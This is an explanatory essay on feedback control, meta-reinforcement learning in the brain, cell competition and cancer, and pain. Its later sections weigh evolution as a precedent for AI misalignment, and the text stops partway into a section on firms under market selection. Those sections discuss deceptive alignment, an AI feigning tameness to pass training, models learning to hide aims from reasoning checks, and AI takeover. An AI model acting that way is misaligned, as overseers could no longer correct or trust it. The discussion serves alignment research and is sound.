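In the textbook account, a region at the base of the brain compares signals from temperature sensors with a set point of about 37 °C. If the body is too warm, it sweats and sends more blood to the skin. If it is too cold, it shivers and sends less blood there. Evaporating a litre of sweat removes about 2,400 kilojoules, so sweating 1.2 litres an hour can offset 800 watts of heat.

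A fever changes the set point. Someone whose set point has risen to 39 °C shivers at 38 °C, but sweats at 38 °C when the fever breaks. Some physiologists, including Andrej Romanovsky, doubt that the body has a single set point. They think sweating, shivering and blood flow have separate control loops with their own thresholds, which together keep the body near 37 °C.

In both accounts, temperature control is feedback control, and it can fail the way the miswired thermostat does. In very humid air, sweat drips off without evaporating, so it hardly cools the body, but the person keeps sweating and losing water.

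### Dopamine and reward

People can avoid the heat by checking a forecast and staying indoors, which takes a brain that has learned what to expect. Neuroscientists' standard account of learning from reward centres on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release as a signal. When a monkey unexpectedly gets juice, its dopamine neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, these neurons fire when the light appears instead, and they briefly stop firing if the juice doesn't arrive.

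The signal therefore resembles a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward *r* and the expected value *V*. A learner can use the error to correct its expectation:

$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

Here α is the learning rate. If the monkey expects 0.5 units of juice and gets 1, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the expectation to 0.55. In the standard account, dopamine makes such corrections by changing the strength of connections between neurons. An animal that learns in this way improves by trial and error, without needing to imagine the future.

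### A second learner in the prefrontal cortex

The account does not easily explain activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Neurons there track recent choices, rewards and values, as if the region had its own learning system. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the dopamine system trains this second learner by slowly adjusting the connections in the prefrontal network over many related tasks. The network can then learn a new task quickly through changes in its activity, while its connections stay nearly the same. The proposal applies the arrangement in *Learning to reinforcement learn* to the brain.

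The evidence in the 2018 paper is six simulations of earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning and froze their connections before testing them. One simulation was based on the psychologist Harry Harlow's work with monkeys. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and got a new pair after six trials. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly, but after long practice they needed only one trial to know which object to choose in the other five. The networks learned to do the same from images, though only 14 of the 50 reached the highest performance, and the published learning curves average those 14.

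In another simulation, the chances of reward were stable in some periods and changed often in others. The network learned faster in the changeable periods, as people do. Its learning rate within the task was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its connections, so the way it learned within the task differed from the way it was trained.

A third simulation used the two-step task, in which action A usually leads to room 1 and action B usually leads to room 2, but each leads to the other room 20% of the time. Suppose an animal chooses A, ends up in room 2 and finds a reward there. A learner that simply repeats rewarded actions will choose A again, but one that uses the structure of the task will choose B, because B is more likely to lead to room 2. Rats and people tend to choose B. The trained network did too, although the method that trained it was the kind that simply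 repeats rewarded actions.

The simulations match the general patterns in the data, though Wang and colleagues did not attempt exact fits. The simulations show that one learner could train another in this way, but not that the brain does. The paper also makes testable predictions, such as that disrupting dopamine during early training should hinder the development of behaviour that uses the structure of a task.

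### Tests in mice and rats

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test so far, in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. They trained mice to lick one of two spouts for water. One spout was more likely to provide water, and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose a spout.

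The researchers used light to switch on a protein that blocks one of the main ways connections between neurons strengthen in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Five mice that received this treatment after every choice for 30 sessions learned the task more slowly than five control mice. The same treatment had no detectable effect in five mice that were already experts. But silencing the region's activity on about 13% of trials made other expert mice largely ignore recent rewards on those trials.

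Slow learning thus depended on changes in connections and fast learning on activity, as the hypothesis predicts. Hattori and colleagues note that other kinds of connection change might contribute to fast learning. They did not manipulate dopamine, so the experiment doesn't show what trains the region.

Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded activity in the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned the rule for finding food in a maze with three patches. The chance of reward in a patch fell while a rat stayed there and recovered only after it went to another. With experience, the rats learned to leave the best patch briefly for a poorer one, then return even if they had just found food in the poorer one. Early in training, a reward lowered the brain's signal for switching patches, but later the signal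 rose even after a reward. In three of the four rats, the signal also came to reset more strongly when the rat entered a new patch, before it knew whether there was food. The recordings show that the fast learning process itself had changed, but Sun and colleagues did not examine the connections responsible.

*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) raises doubts about dopamine's part in the hypothesis. Mice performed a version of the two-step task, and rewards strongly influenced their later choices and their dopamine activity. Yet activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons when the outcome arrived did not change what the mice chose next. This fits the idea that experienced animals learn quickly without dopamine changing their connections on each trial, but it fits less well with a version of the hypothesis in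 which dopamine also informs the prefrontal network about recent rewards. In an earlier experiment, which Wang and colleagues simulated, manipulating dopamine did alter choices, so the effect may depend on the task.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their results with a different model, in which the cortex learns by predicting what the animal will observe, and only deeper brain regions learn from reward errors. In both models slow learning produces a faster process, but the models differ in what the slow learning optimises in the cortex. In people, *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* (2026) also found adaptation at two speeds but could not locate the fast and slow learning in the brain.

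None of these experiments shows that the fast process is a search, because a compact rule might produce the same choices, as in the T-maze. The best evidence that animals compare candidates comes from recordings of rats pausing at a fork in a maze. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that, during these pauses, neurons that normally fire when the rat is in a particular place fired in sequence for places ahead, along one arm and then the other. Later recordings found that neurons that respond to reward also become active at such forks. This resembles a chess program following each move in turn, although nobody has identified the full scoring rule in a rat's brain.

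### Selection among the body's own cells

The immune system concentrates mutation on antibody genes and makes a B cell's survival depend on signals from other cells. Cells elsewhere in the body also mutate and compete, but not over a task that is useful to the organism. Martincorena (2019) points out in *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* that this selection, whose best-known result is cancer, favours changes that benefit the cell, whatever they do to the organism.

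Cells compete long before a tumour forms. *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues, 2018) reports on 844 small samples of healthy tissue from the gullets of nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. Cells from donors in their twenties had at least several hundred mutations each, and those from the oldest donors had more than 2,000. The researchers found that mutations in 14 genes had caused some clones, which are groups of cells descended from one mutant, to spread.

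They detected selection by comparing the number of mutations that alter a protein with the number of silent ones that don't. After correction for how often each kind arises, the ratio of the first to the second should be 1 if selection has no effect. For mutations that cut a protein short, the ratio across the 74 genes they studied was 8.6. This means that without selection, only 1 of every 8.6 such mutations they found would have spread enough to be detected, so selection accounts for the other 7.6, or about 88%.

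In *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (2025), Lawson, Abascal and colleagues used a more sensitive method on mouth swabs from 1,042 people. They found selection on 46 genes and estimated that 10–20% of the cells in the mouth lining of older people have mutations that helped those cells spread. Both studies compared healthy tissue with cancers.

| Gene | Cells with a mutation in healthy gullets, middle-aged and older donors | Gullet cancers with a mutation | Cells with a mutation in healthy mouths, ages 65–85 | Head and neck cancers with a mutation |
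|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NOTCH1* | 12–80% | About 10% | About 10% | 16% |
| *TP53* | 2–37% | Over 90% | About 3% | 69% |

A mutation can therefore spread widely among cells without leading to cancer. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (2023) explains how this happens in mice. Cells that have lost *Notch1* make normal neighbours mature and stop dividing, then divide to fill the space. Once they have taken over an area, they behave almost normally again, and the mutation impairs tumour growth. *TP53* mutations, by contrast, are much more common in cancers than in healthy tissue, which suggests they help a clone become malignant.

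These percentages are measurements, and the evidence for selection is strong. How the spread of mutant clones affects the body is less certain. Martincorena suggests that it may gradually impair tissues and contribute to ageing, but the sequencing studies did not test this.

### How bodies restrain their cells

One defence is accurate copying. A human cell has about 6 billion DNA letters and acquires roughly one new mutation per division. At one error per million letters, it would acquire about 6,000 per division. Branwen argues that humans could not exist with that error rate, because selection on whole organisms would be too weak to remove the damage.

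Cells also respond to damage that has occurred. The protein made by *TP53* can stop a damaged cell from dividing or cause it to die, which is one reason cancers so often have mutations in this gene. Elephants have about 20 copies of the gene, whereas people have one, and this may help explain why such large animals rarely get cancer.

Tissue structure limits how far a mutant can spread. The gullet constantly sheds cells from its surface, and most clones stay small. Cancer usually requires several mutations in the same cell, and a clone of 10,000 cells has 100 times as many chances to acquire the next mutation as a clone of 100. Martincorena therefore thinks small clones help explain why cancer is much rarer than the mutations that can contribute to it.

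Competition between cells can suppress tumours. According to *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis* (2024), healthy cells often eliminate mutant neighbours, for example by pushing them out of the tissue. A review of gullet cancer, *The Molecular Characterization of Genetic Abnormalities in Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, describes mice in which a chemical from tobacco smoke caused many mutations, but competition with the surrounding tissue eliminated most of the new tumours. Competition sometimes helps mutants instead, such as cells with *NOTCH1* mutations. *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals* (2024) cites an argument that many tumour mutations mainly hide weaknesses that would otherwise make the cells lose the competition.

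Like affinity maturation, cancer involves no planning and is an optimiser only in the loose sense that applies to evolution. Selection on whole animals can favour better defences, but it acts most strongly on cancers that kill before or during the reproductive years. Cells reproduce much faster than animals, so a harmful clone can spread through a body long before selection among animals has any effect.

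### Pain as a check on planning

Planning can also harm the planner. An athlete may keep playing on an injured leg because the match matters more at that moment. Branwen asks why injuries hurt, when the brain could have used a neutral warning that a person can consider and dismiss, and suggests that people would dismiss it too often. Pain counts against every plan that damages the body, and the planner can outweigh it with other reasons but cannot remove it. People accept injections despite the pain, and a few have sawn off a trapped hand to survive.

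Branwen illustrates the danger with an imaginary mind that enjoys running across burning sand because it plans to reach water on the other side. If there is no water, nothing makes this mind stop. Ordinary runners feel their feet burning however good the plan seems, and the pain eventually makes them reconsider.

Being born unable to feel pain can be dangerous. In 2006 geneticists led by James Cox and Geoffrey Woods traced the condition in three families in Pakistan to the gene *SCN9A*. All six people examined had injured their lips or tongues by biting them. A boy in one of the families had put knives through his arms in street performances, and died after jumping off a roof. Branwen also describes the Marsili family, who feel pain only briefly and often break bones without noticing the full damage, and Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who regularly burns or cuts herself doing housework.

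These cases are good evidence that pain protects the body. They don't show why it has to be unpleasant, because most of these people lack both the information about their injuries and the unpleasant feeling. Some other conditions separate the two. For example, patients who receive morphine after pain has begun sometimes report that the pain is as intense as ever but no longer bothers them.

The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build an artificial substitute for pain for people who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. His team made gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer of danger, but patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. The team then added electric shocks, and some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

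| Situation | Warns of damage | Unpleasant | Easy to switch off | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pain | Yes | Yes | No | Usually protect the injury |
| Born without pain | No | No | – | Often fail to notice injuries |
| Brand's warning signals | Yes | No | – | Ignore them when inconvenient |
| Brand's electric shocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Switch them off for risky tasks |

Branwen's explanation of why pain evolved is an interpretation of the patients' observed behaviour. The last row supports the explanation best, since these patients had both the information and an unpleasant signal. But the evidence comes from Brand's own account of a failed project, not a controlled trial. The patients may also have distrusted a crude device or found that it gave too many false alarms.

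Branwen calls pain a "ground truth", which is too strong. Chronic pain can persist after an injury has healed, and soldiers may feel nothing from a serious wound during a battle. Pain is an evolved proxy for damage, like the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' simulation. Although it is sometimes wrong, it works as a check because the planner has little control over it. Branwen extends the argument to mental fatigue, as a built-in cost that stops people from spending too long on one task, but this depends on an uncertain theory of willpower. A more direct test of the account of pain would compare an accurate prosthesis whose shocks the wearer couldn't turn off with an identical one that had a switch.

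## The dispute over evolution as a precedent for AI training

Pain, hunger and affection helped people's ancestors to leave descendants, but few people plan their lives around leaving as many as possible. Some AI researchers warn that if natural selection produced planners that want other things, training may produce AI systems that want something other than what their developers trained them to do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies heavily on this precedent. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* calls it the book's primary argument against current alignment methods. Critics reply that AI training differs from evolution in the most important ways.

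### The premises

The outer objective in this argument is *inclusive fitness*, which is roughly the number of copies of an individual's genes that reach later generations because of what the individual does. It includes help to relatives, weighted by relatedness, which is one half for a child or full sibling and one quarter for a niece. Someone who gave up having one child so that a sister could raise three more would increase their inclusive fitness, because 3 × ¼ is more than 1 × ½.

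The argument has five premises:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive fitness.
2. It produced brains that plan, so people are inner optimisers.
3. People's plans aim at things other than inclusive fitness.
4. In the world people have since built, pursuing those things no longer leads to the most descendants.
5. AI training resembles natural selection in whatever caused this.

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why selection would build many wants instead of one. An early animal could not work out that eating sugary food in autumn would give it the fat it needed to survive the winter and mate in spring, so selection made sugar itself rewarding. When brains later became able to plan, they planned how to get the existing rewards, which was a much smaller change than replacing all the rewards with a single desire for fitness.

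Yudkowsky accepts that a pure fitness-maximiser is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving animals don't reproduce. But it would need detailed knowledge of what leads to reproduction, which biologists acquired only recently, and evolution cannot redesign a whole brain at once.

The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers, a phrase Yudkowsky adopted. People continue to like sugar even where it makes them ill, whereas a fitness-maximiser would lose interest in it. The two descriptions predict different behaviour only when an adaptation stops serving fitness, which is common in modern life.

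### What people do about children and relatives

According to the United Nations, the average number of births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to about 2.3 in 2024. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level that keeps a population stable where few children die. Deaths before the age of five also fell, from about 9% to under 4%, but better survival does not explain the drop in births, because the number of children per woman who reach that age fell too, from about 3.0 to 2.2. Most people could feed more children than they are raising.

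Having fewer children might still lead to more descendants in the long run if those children grew up richer and had larger families themselves. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants up to 2009. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, but small families led to fewer descendants in every later generation the study covered. This is good evidence that low fertility in rich countries doesn't increase fitness in the long run.

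Contraceptive use is evidence for a narrower claim, that people want sex even when they do not want it to lead to pregnancy. The World Health Organization estimates that 874 million of the world's 1.9 billion women of reproductive age used modern contraception in 2021. Many of them already had children or wanted some later, so the figure does not show that people don't want children. In a 2022 survey of adults in Michigan, about 22% neither had children nor wanted any.

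People also limited their families long before modern contraception. In the 1980s, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia. But a mother who can carry and feed only one infant may raise more survivors by abandoning another, so this practice, unlike Swedish family sizes, is compatible with maximising fitness.

Sperm donation is a more direct test of what men aim at. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children. Most men could have far more children by donating than by raising families, yet few try. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, writes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that men who wanted fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to donate. The few enthusiastic donors show that a person can adopt something close to fitness as a goal, but selection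 did not make that goal common.

The proxy people use to recognise relatives still works fairly well. A 1987 study of 1,000 wills in British Columbia found that people left about 46% of their wealth to relatives who shared half their genes, 8% to those who shared a quarter, and under 1% to more distant kin. Most of the rest went to spouses. But people don't detect shared genes directly. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups. Of 2,769 marriages, the anthropologist Joseph Shepher found only 14 between people from the same group, and none of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. Growing up with someone seems to act as a sign of kinship and discourage attraction, even between people who aren't related.

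The premises about human motives therefore have good support. One objection is that people still want the things selection favoured, such as food, sex and children, so nothing has gone wrong. Byrnes agrees that the drives survive, but points out that how people act on them would have been very hard to predict from the drives alone.

### Whether people are a failure or a success

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that the size of the human population matters more than people's motives. There are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, a ratio of more than 25,000 to one. If intelligence tended to make species stop wanting to reproduce, Cannell would expect ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders died out. He acknowledges that people could only observe a world where their own species survived, but this doesn't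 explain the absence of other species' ruins. That absence is weak evidence, though, because perhaps no other species ever became intelligent enough to build a civilisation.

Critics object that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, rather than large populations. Suppose the carriers of a gene have 10% more offspring than other animals but damage the food supply, so that their habitat can support 1,000 animals if none carry the gene but only 500 if all do. The gene spreads to every animal and the population halves. Cannell replies that a gene that drives its species to extinction isn't successful by any sensible measure, and that selection also acts between groups and species.

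In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Cannell debates this with TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous critic who argues that people developed technology for their own purposes and that larger populations were a temporary by-product. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline, so Cannell's score depends partly on when one measures it. TekhneMakre also came to doubt that evolution has a "utility function", or a fixed standard for ranking outcomes. But the argument from evolution depends only on the weaker claim that a process selected hard for one thing and produced planners that pursue another.

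Selection may eventually correct the mismatch. The Amish, a North American religious community with large families, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024. If a group that begins as 1% of a population has twice as many children per person as everyone else, and its descendants keep its habits, it becomes the majority in seven generations. Seven generations take nearly two centuries, and many descendants may change their habits in that time.

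Cannell and TekhneMakre are partly answering different questions. The human case shows that an inner optimiser can have the wrong objective, but not that the outcome then scores zero on the outer objective. Cannell finds this reassuring about AI, because a large population can do well on average even when many of its members are badly misaligned. He accepts that this reassurance would not hold if one AI suddenly took over the world. He guesses that a single person with such power would have a 50% to 90% chance of leaving a world that scored well on fitness, and he calls the equivalent risk from AI high.

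### A billion inner steps for each outer step

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) disputes the comparison between evolution and AI training. He is responding to Soares's prediction that AI abilities will at some point spread rapidly to many new fields while alignment fails to keep up. Soares compares this to the rise of human civilisation, which was very fast by evolutionary standards.

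Pope attributes that rise to culture, which removed a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. A brain that makes just two learning updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Death erases what the brain learned, but culture allowed people to pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as through genes, assuming that a brain update carries as much information as an evolutionary step.

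Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because each step starts from the parameters that the last one left. Developers also put most of their computation into one large training run instead of millions of small ones that they throw away. Pope thinks that to repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to do three things:

- deliberately create an inner optimiser whose objective makes no mention of human values
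- give it billions of times as much optimising power as the outer process
- let it run without supervision

Pope also argues that differences in motives between ancient and modern people reveal little about how one trained model would behave in a new situation. Each child learns afresh from rewards in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like two models trained on different data. The usual account instead treats people as a single system that trained in the ancestral environment and now operates in a new one.

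This is a strong objection to using contraception as an example of a finished network going wrong after release. But people do not have to grow up with an invention to use it in ways that reduce their fitness. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and by 1965 more than 6 million American women were taking it, nearly all of whom had grown up without it. Pope would point out that these women were still learning, but they were not new training runs either.

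*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that the three conditions are stricter than necessary. An inner optimiser is equally dangerous if it arises by accident. It only needs to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, not billions of times more powerful. Supervision can also exist without being effective. If what people want depends on the details of what each generation learns, what an AI wants may also depend on details of its training, which developers change with every new model.

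The response also challenges the claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. If people had turned out to pursue fitness consciously, researchers would surely have become more optimistic about AI, so the opposite finding should make them somewhat less optimistic. How much less depends on how well Pope's explanation works. Suppose the probability that people would end up wanting things other than fitness is 0.95 if outer optimisers generally fail to pass on their objectives, and 0.7 if they generally succeed but evolution has special defects. Someone who began with even odds on general failure should then move to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.7), or about 58%. Direct evidence about trained networks could easily outweigh this small change. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on the analogy instead of such evidence.

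### When engineers write the learning algorithm

Byrnes reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason across as many fields as people can. Byrnes compares evolution to the engineers, the human genome to the code they write, lifetime learning to training, and an adult to the trained model.

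He expects people to keep designing learning algorithms because these are slow to run but rest on fairly simple principles. An image classifier, by contrast, runs in milliseconds but contains too many details for anyone to write by hand, so automated search suits it well. If testing one candidate learner took a month, an outer search would get only 120 results in ten years. That might be enough to adjust a few settings, but not to invent a learning algorithm from scratch.

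Byrnes adds that an evolution-like project would have to solve the hardest problem, building an understanding of the world, twice. The outer algorithm would have to do it during training, and the inner algorithm would then have to do it on its own, by a different method that nobody had designed. Engineers who had a good outer algorithm could instead leave it running while people used the system.

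Byrnes allowed one exception. The analogy with evolution would be plausible if training produced a model that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can also extend it indefinitely without further changes to its parameters. He thought it unlikely that training would produce both abilities, because a model that already knows the answer gains nothing by learning it. ORBIT avoids this problem by hiding details of each puzzle that the model can discover only by trying. DiscoRL has also weakened his observation that people invented every successful learning algorithm, although people still designed much of the surrounding system. The exception now looks much less remote than it did in 2021.

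Byrnes still expects difficult problems of inner alignment even when engineers write the learning algorithm, because they also have to choose its rewards. Similarly, according to a comment on *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, brains are a closer comparison than evolution, and knowledge of deep learning is a better guide than either. The comparison with brains is not entirely reassuring, because people can learn wants that differ from their built-in rewards. For example, many people who know that cocaine is pleasurable don't want to take it.

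In 2025 Byrnes replaced evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who wants people to have high inclusive fitness. Ev chooses their drives, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago and then leaves. When she returns, people are taking weight-loss drugs, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and using birth control. Ev designed every drive and saw people behave well in her tests, but they later invented options that the tests did not include.

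The story avoids Pope's objection because it depends on Ev's absence, not on evolution's wasteful generations. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* also treats the degree of supervision as the central issue. AI developers can inspect and correct a system while it works, which Ev never did. Byrnes considers this a much bigger advantage than testing before release, because tests cannot cover ideas the system has not had yet. But the advantage shrinks if an AI works faster than people can check, or if its work becomes too hard for them to judge.

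### Breeding instead of wild selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. They are responding to a related argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that competition will favour selfish AI systems just as natural selection favours selfish animals. Hendrycks points out that AI systems vary, that some spread more than others, and that new ones inherit features from old ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that this meets the minimal definition of natural selection. They reply that so does dog breeding, which has produced many obedient and gentle animals because breeders decided which dogs would reproduce.

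A long experiment with foxes shows how effective breeding for behaviour can be. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev's team in Siberia bred the farm foxes that were friendliest to people. Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of pups were in the tamest class after ten generations and 35% after twenty. The breeders selected for the behaviour they wanted, whereas natural selection never favoured people for wanting fitness as such.

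Breeders can also select for the wrong thing. Hens in a shared cage may injure each other, so breeding from the best individual layers can favour aggressive birds. In 1996 the geneticist William Muir described a programme that selected hens by how well their whole group did. Annual deaths fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. The comparison with domestication therefore makes the developers' choice of score more important. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred dogs to fight and may build AI for war.

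Paul Christiano made a similar comparison in 2022. He thought humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, but that the method might break down at abilities far beyond it. Dog breeding cannot test this, because no dog understands the breeder's plan. An AI that understands its trainers' plan might act tame to pass selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that such deception presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument requires selfishness to build up over many generations. It is less effective against the argument for deceptive alignment, because deceptive alignment can start from any lasting objective other than the intended one.

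Boudry and Friederich add that their reassurance would no longer hold if AI systems copied themselves and competed for computing power without human control. Such systems would be like animals that become feral when people no longer control their breeding, and selection could then favour the traits that Hendrycks fears.

### Models that reason at length

Pope wrote before developers began training language models to produce very long reasoning. Some people now suggest that this training restores the two levels he thought were missing. The model tries ideas and corrects mistakes as it writes. Training then rewards the final answer, and the text of the attempt is discarded. This looks like a lifetime of learning followed by one small step of selection.

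The likeness is only partial. A 12,000-token attempt is 100,000 times shorter than Pope's 1.2 billion brain updates. Training can also adjust the probability of every token in a successful attempt, so some of what the model worked out survives in its parameters. Unlike a newborn, the model starts each attempt with a great deal about human values already in its parameters.

Developers can make the likeness to evolution stronger or weaker. If they read a model's written reasoning and correct bad aims, they supervise the inner process in a way evolution never could, though the model may learn from this correction to leave its aims out of the text. If the model reasons in internal numbers that people cannot read, this supervision becomes much harder. An agent that saves notes for later sessions also has something like culture, because what it learns in one session can survive without any change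 to its parameters.

### Where the precedent applies

The premises about people are well supported, although natural selection may not have a single objective. The premise that AI training resembles natural selection is true of some training methods and mostly false of others.

| Kind of training | Likeness to natural selection | Main difference | Strength of the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Scores outputs, not aims | Each step keeps and refines what the model has learned | Weak |
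| Rewards from tests or human ratings | Can favour a proxy | Developers choose the score and can change it | Moderate, with breeding as the closer comparison |
| Rewards for answers after long reasoning | Discards the text of each attempt | Updates reach every token, and the model already knows about human values | Moderate, and stronger with less supervision |
| Outer search for a reward or learning rule | New learners start afresh and lose what they learned | People choose the tasks and the outer score | Strong |
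| Continued learning after release | New knowledge creates options that nobody tested | Developers can watch and retrain the system | Strong if they rarely do so |

Evolved Policy Gradients and DiscoRL belong in the fourth row, but they are narrow systems whose designers scored them on games and simulated robots. General-purpose language models come mainly from the first three kinds of training. For these models, the human precedent is most useful as proof that strong selection can produce a capable planner whose objective differs from the one it was selected for. It is not a basis for estimating how likely this is, because Yudkowsky's explanation, that early brains could not represent fitness, does not apply to a model that can explain its developers' intentions before its reward training begins.

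## Evidence from economics: firms under market selection

A market removes firms that run out of money, while each firm makes its own plans and judges them against its own targets. The market is therefore an outer optimiser in the loose sense, and a firm that compares plans is an inner one. Firms' targets are easier to study than those of animals or trained networks, because firms write many of them down and accountants record the results. But markets did not create the ability to plan, since the people who founded the firms already had it, so evidence from economics can show what planners under selection aim for but little about how planning first arises.

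### Why firms exist

Prices coordinate trade between firms, but not most of the work inside them. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase observed that a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it, not because relative prices have changed. He asked why this central planning exists in a market economy at all, if prices coordinate production so well.

His answer was that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and they often can't specify what they will need from a supplier next year. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. Management has costs too, and they rise as a firm grows and its managers make more mistakes. Suppose every outside contract costs £100 to arrange, while managing one task inside the firm costs £10,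 a second £20, a third £30 and so on. The firm saves money on each of the first nine tasks it takes on, breaks even on the tenth, and buys the rest on the market.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* calls the market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". The market compares the offers people make, but somebody has to work out what to offer. If a company hires a contractor to clean its offices, the contractor still has to decide who cleans which floor and when. Large companies now use programs to solve planning problems with millions of variables, such as how to route a fleet of cars or share out work between computers in a data centre. These programs compare explicit candidates using an explicit score, so firms that use them are inner optimisers even in the strict sense.

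### Selection by realised profit

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that a market can select efficient firms even if nobody in them knows what efficiency requires. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveller has changed route. Similarly, if wages rise, firms that happen to employ fewer people per machine will have lower costs and survive more often. The average firm will then use less labour, even if wages never affect how many people any owner hires.

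In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it realises a profit, whatever its owner intended. It doesn't have to make as much profit as possible, only to do better than its actual competitors.

Luck can also keep a firm alive. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which good and bad luck persist from year to year and are sometimes extreme. In this model, the best results come mostly from luck, and selection can even work against the most skilled firms.

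In 1953 Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that firms which happen to act as if they were maximising expected returns will prosper and expand while others lose resources, so economists can assume that firms maximise. He compared this to predicting an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the mathematics of colliding balls. *A Tale of Two Classics* objects that this is what biologists call naive adaptationism, which assumes, without testing other explanations, that selection has made something optimal.

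In 1964, the economist Sidney Winter identified a gap in Friedman's argument. Friedman allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit or chance, but selection can only build on behaviour that lasts. Suppose half of an industry's capital belongs to firms with a good pricing rule and grows by 10% a year, while the other half belongs to firms with a bad rule and shrinks by 10%. If firms keep their rules, those using the good rule hold 88% of the capital after ten years. If each firm picks a rule at random every year, those using the good rule hold about half of the capital however long the market runs. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, credits Winter with trying to identify when a market would select maximisers.

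Winter later built models with Richard Nelson in which the firms that earn the most come to dominate. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that these models keep prices fixed and give every firm the same technology, so the firms that earn the most also reinvest the most. But real prices change as firms grow. A method that is cheapest while few firms use it may become expensive once its users have bid up the price of materials, and a less efficient rival can then overtake them. Blume and Easley proved in 2002 that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in this way.

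### A profit maximiser that is sure to fail

Even with steady prices and lasting habits, the firms that survive need not be the ones that maximise profit. Suppose a firm starts with 3 units of cash. In each round it wins 1 unit with probability 0.6 or loses 1 with probability 0.4, and it closes for good if its cash reaches zero. If it keeps all its earnings, the chance *q* that it ever falls by one unit satisfies

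$$q=0.4+0.6\,q^2$$

because it either loses at once or wins and then has to fall by two units. The relevant solution is *q* = 2/3. The firm has to fall by one unit three times to fail, so it survives for ever with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70.

But owners who never take money out gain nothing from this. Suppose they instead set a maximum reserve and pay themselves everything above it. Suppose also that they value a payment 1% less for each round they wait. The reserve they choose then determines both their profit and how long the firm lasts.

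| Maximum reserve | Value of payments to the owners | Average life in rounds | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 21 | 0 |
| 9 | 11.7 | 391 | 0 |
| 20 | 7.7 | About 35,000 | 0 |
| No limit | 0 | – | 0.70 |

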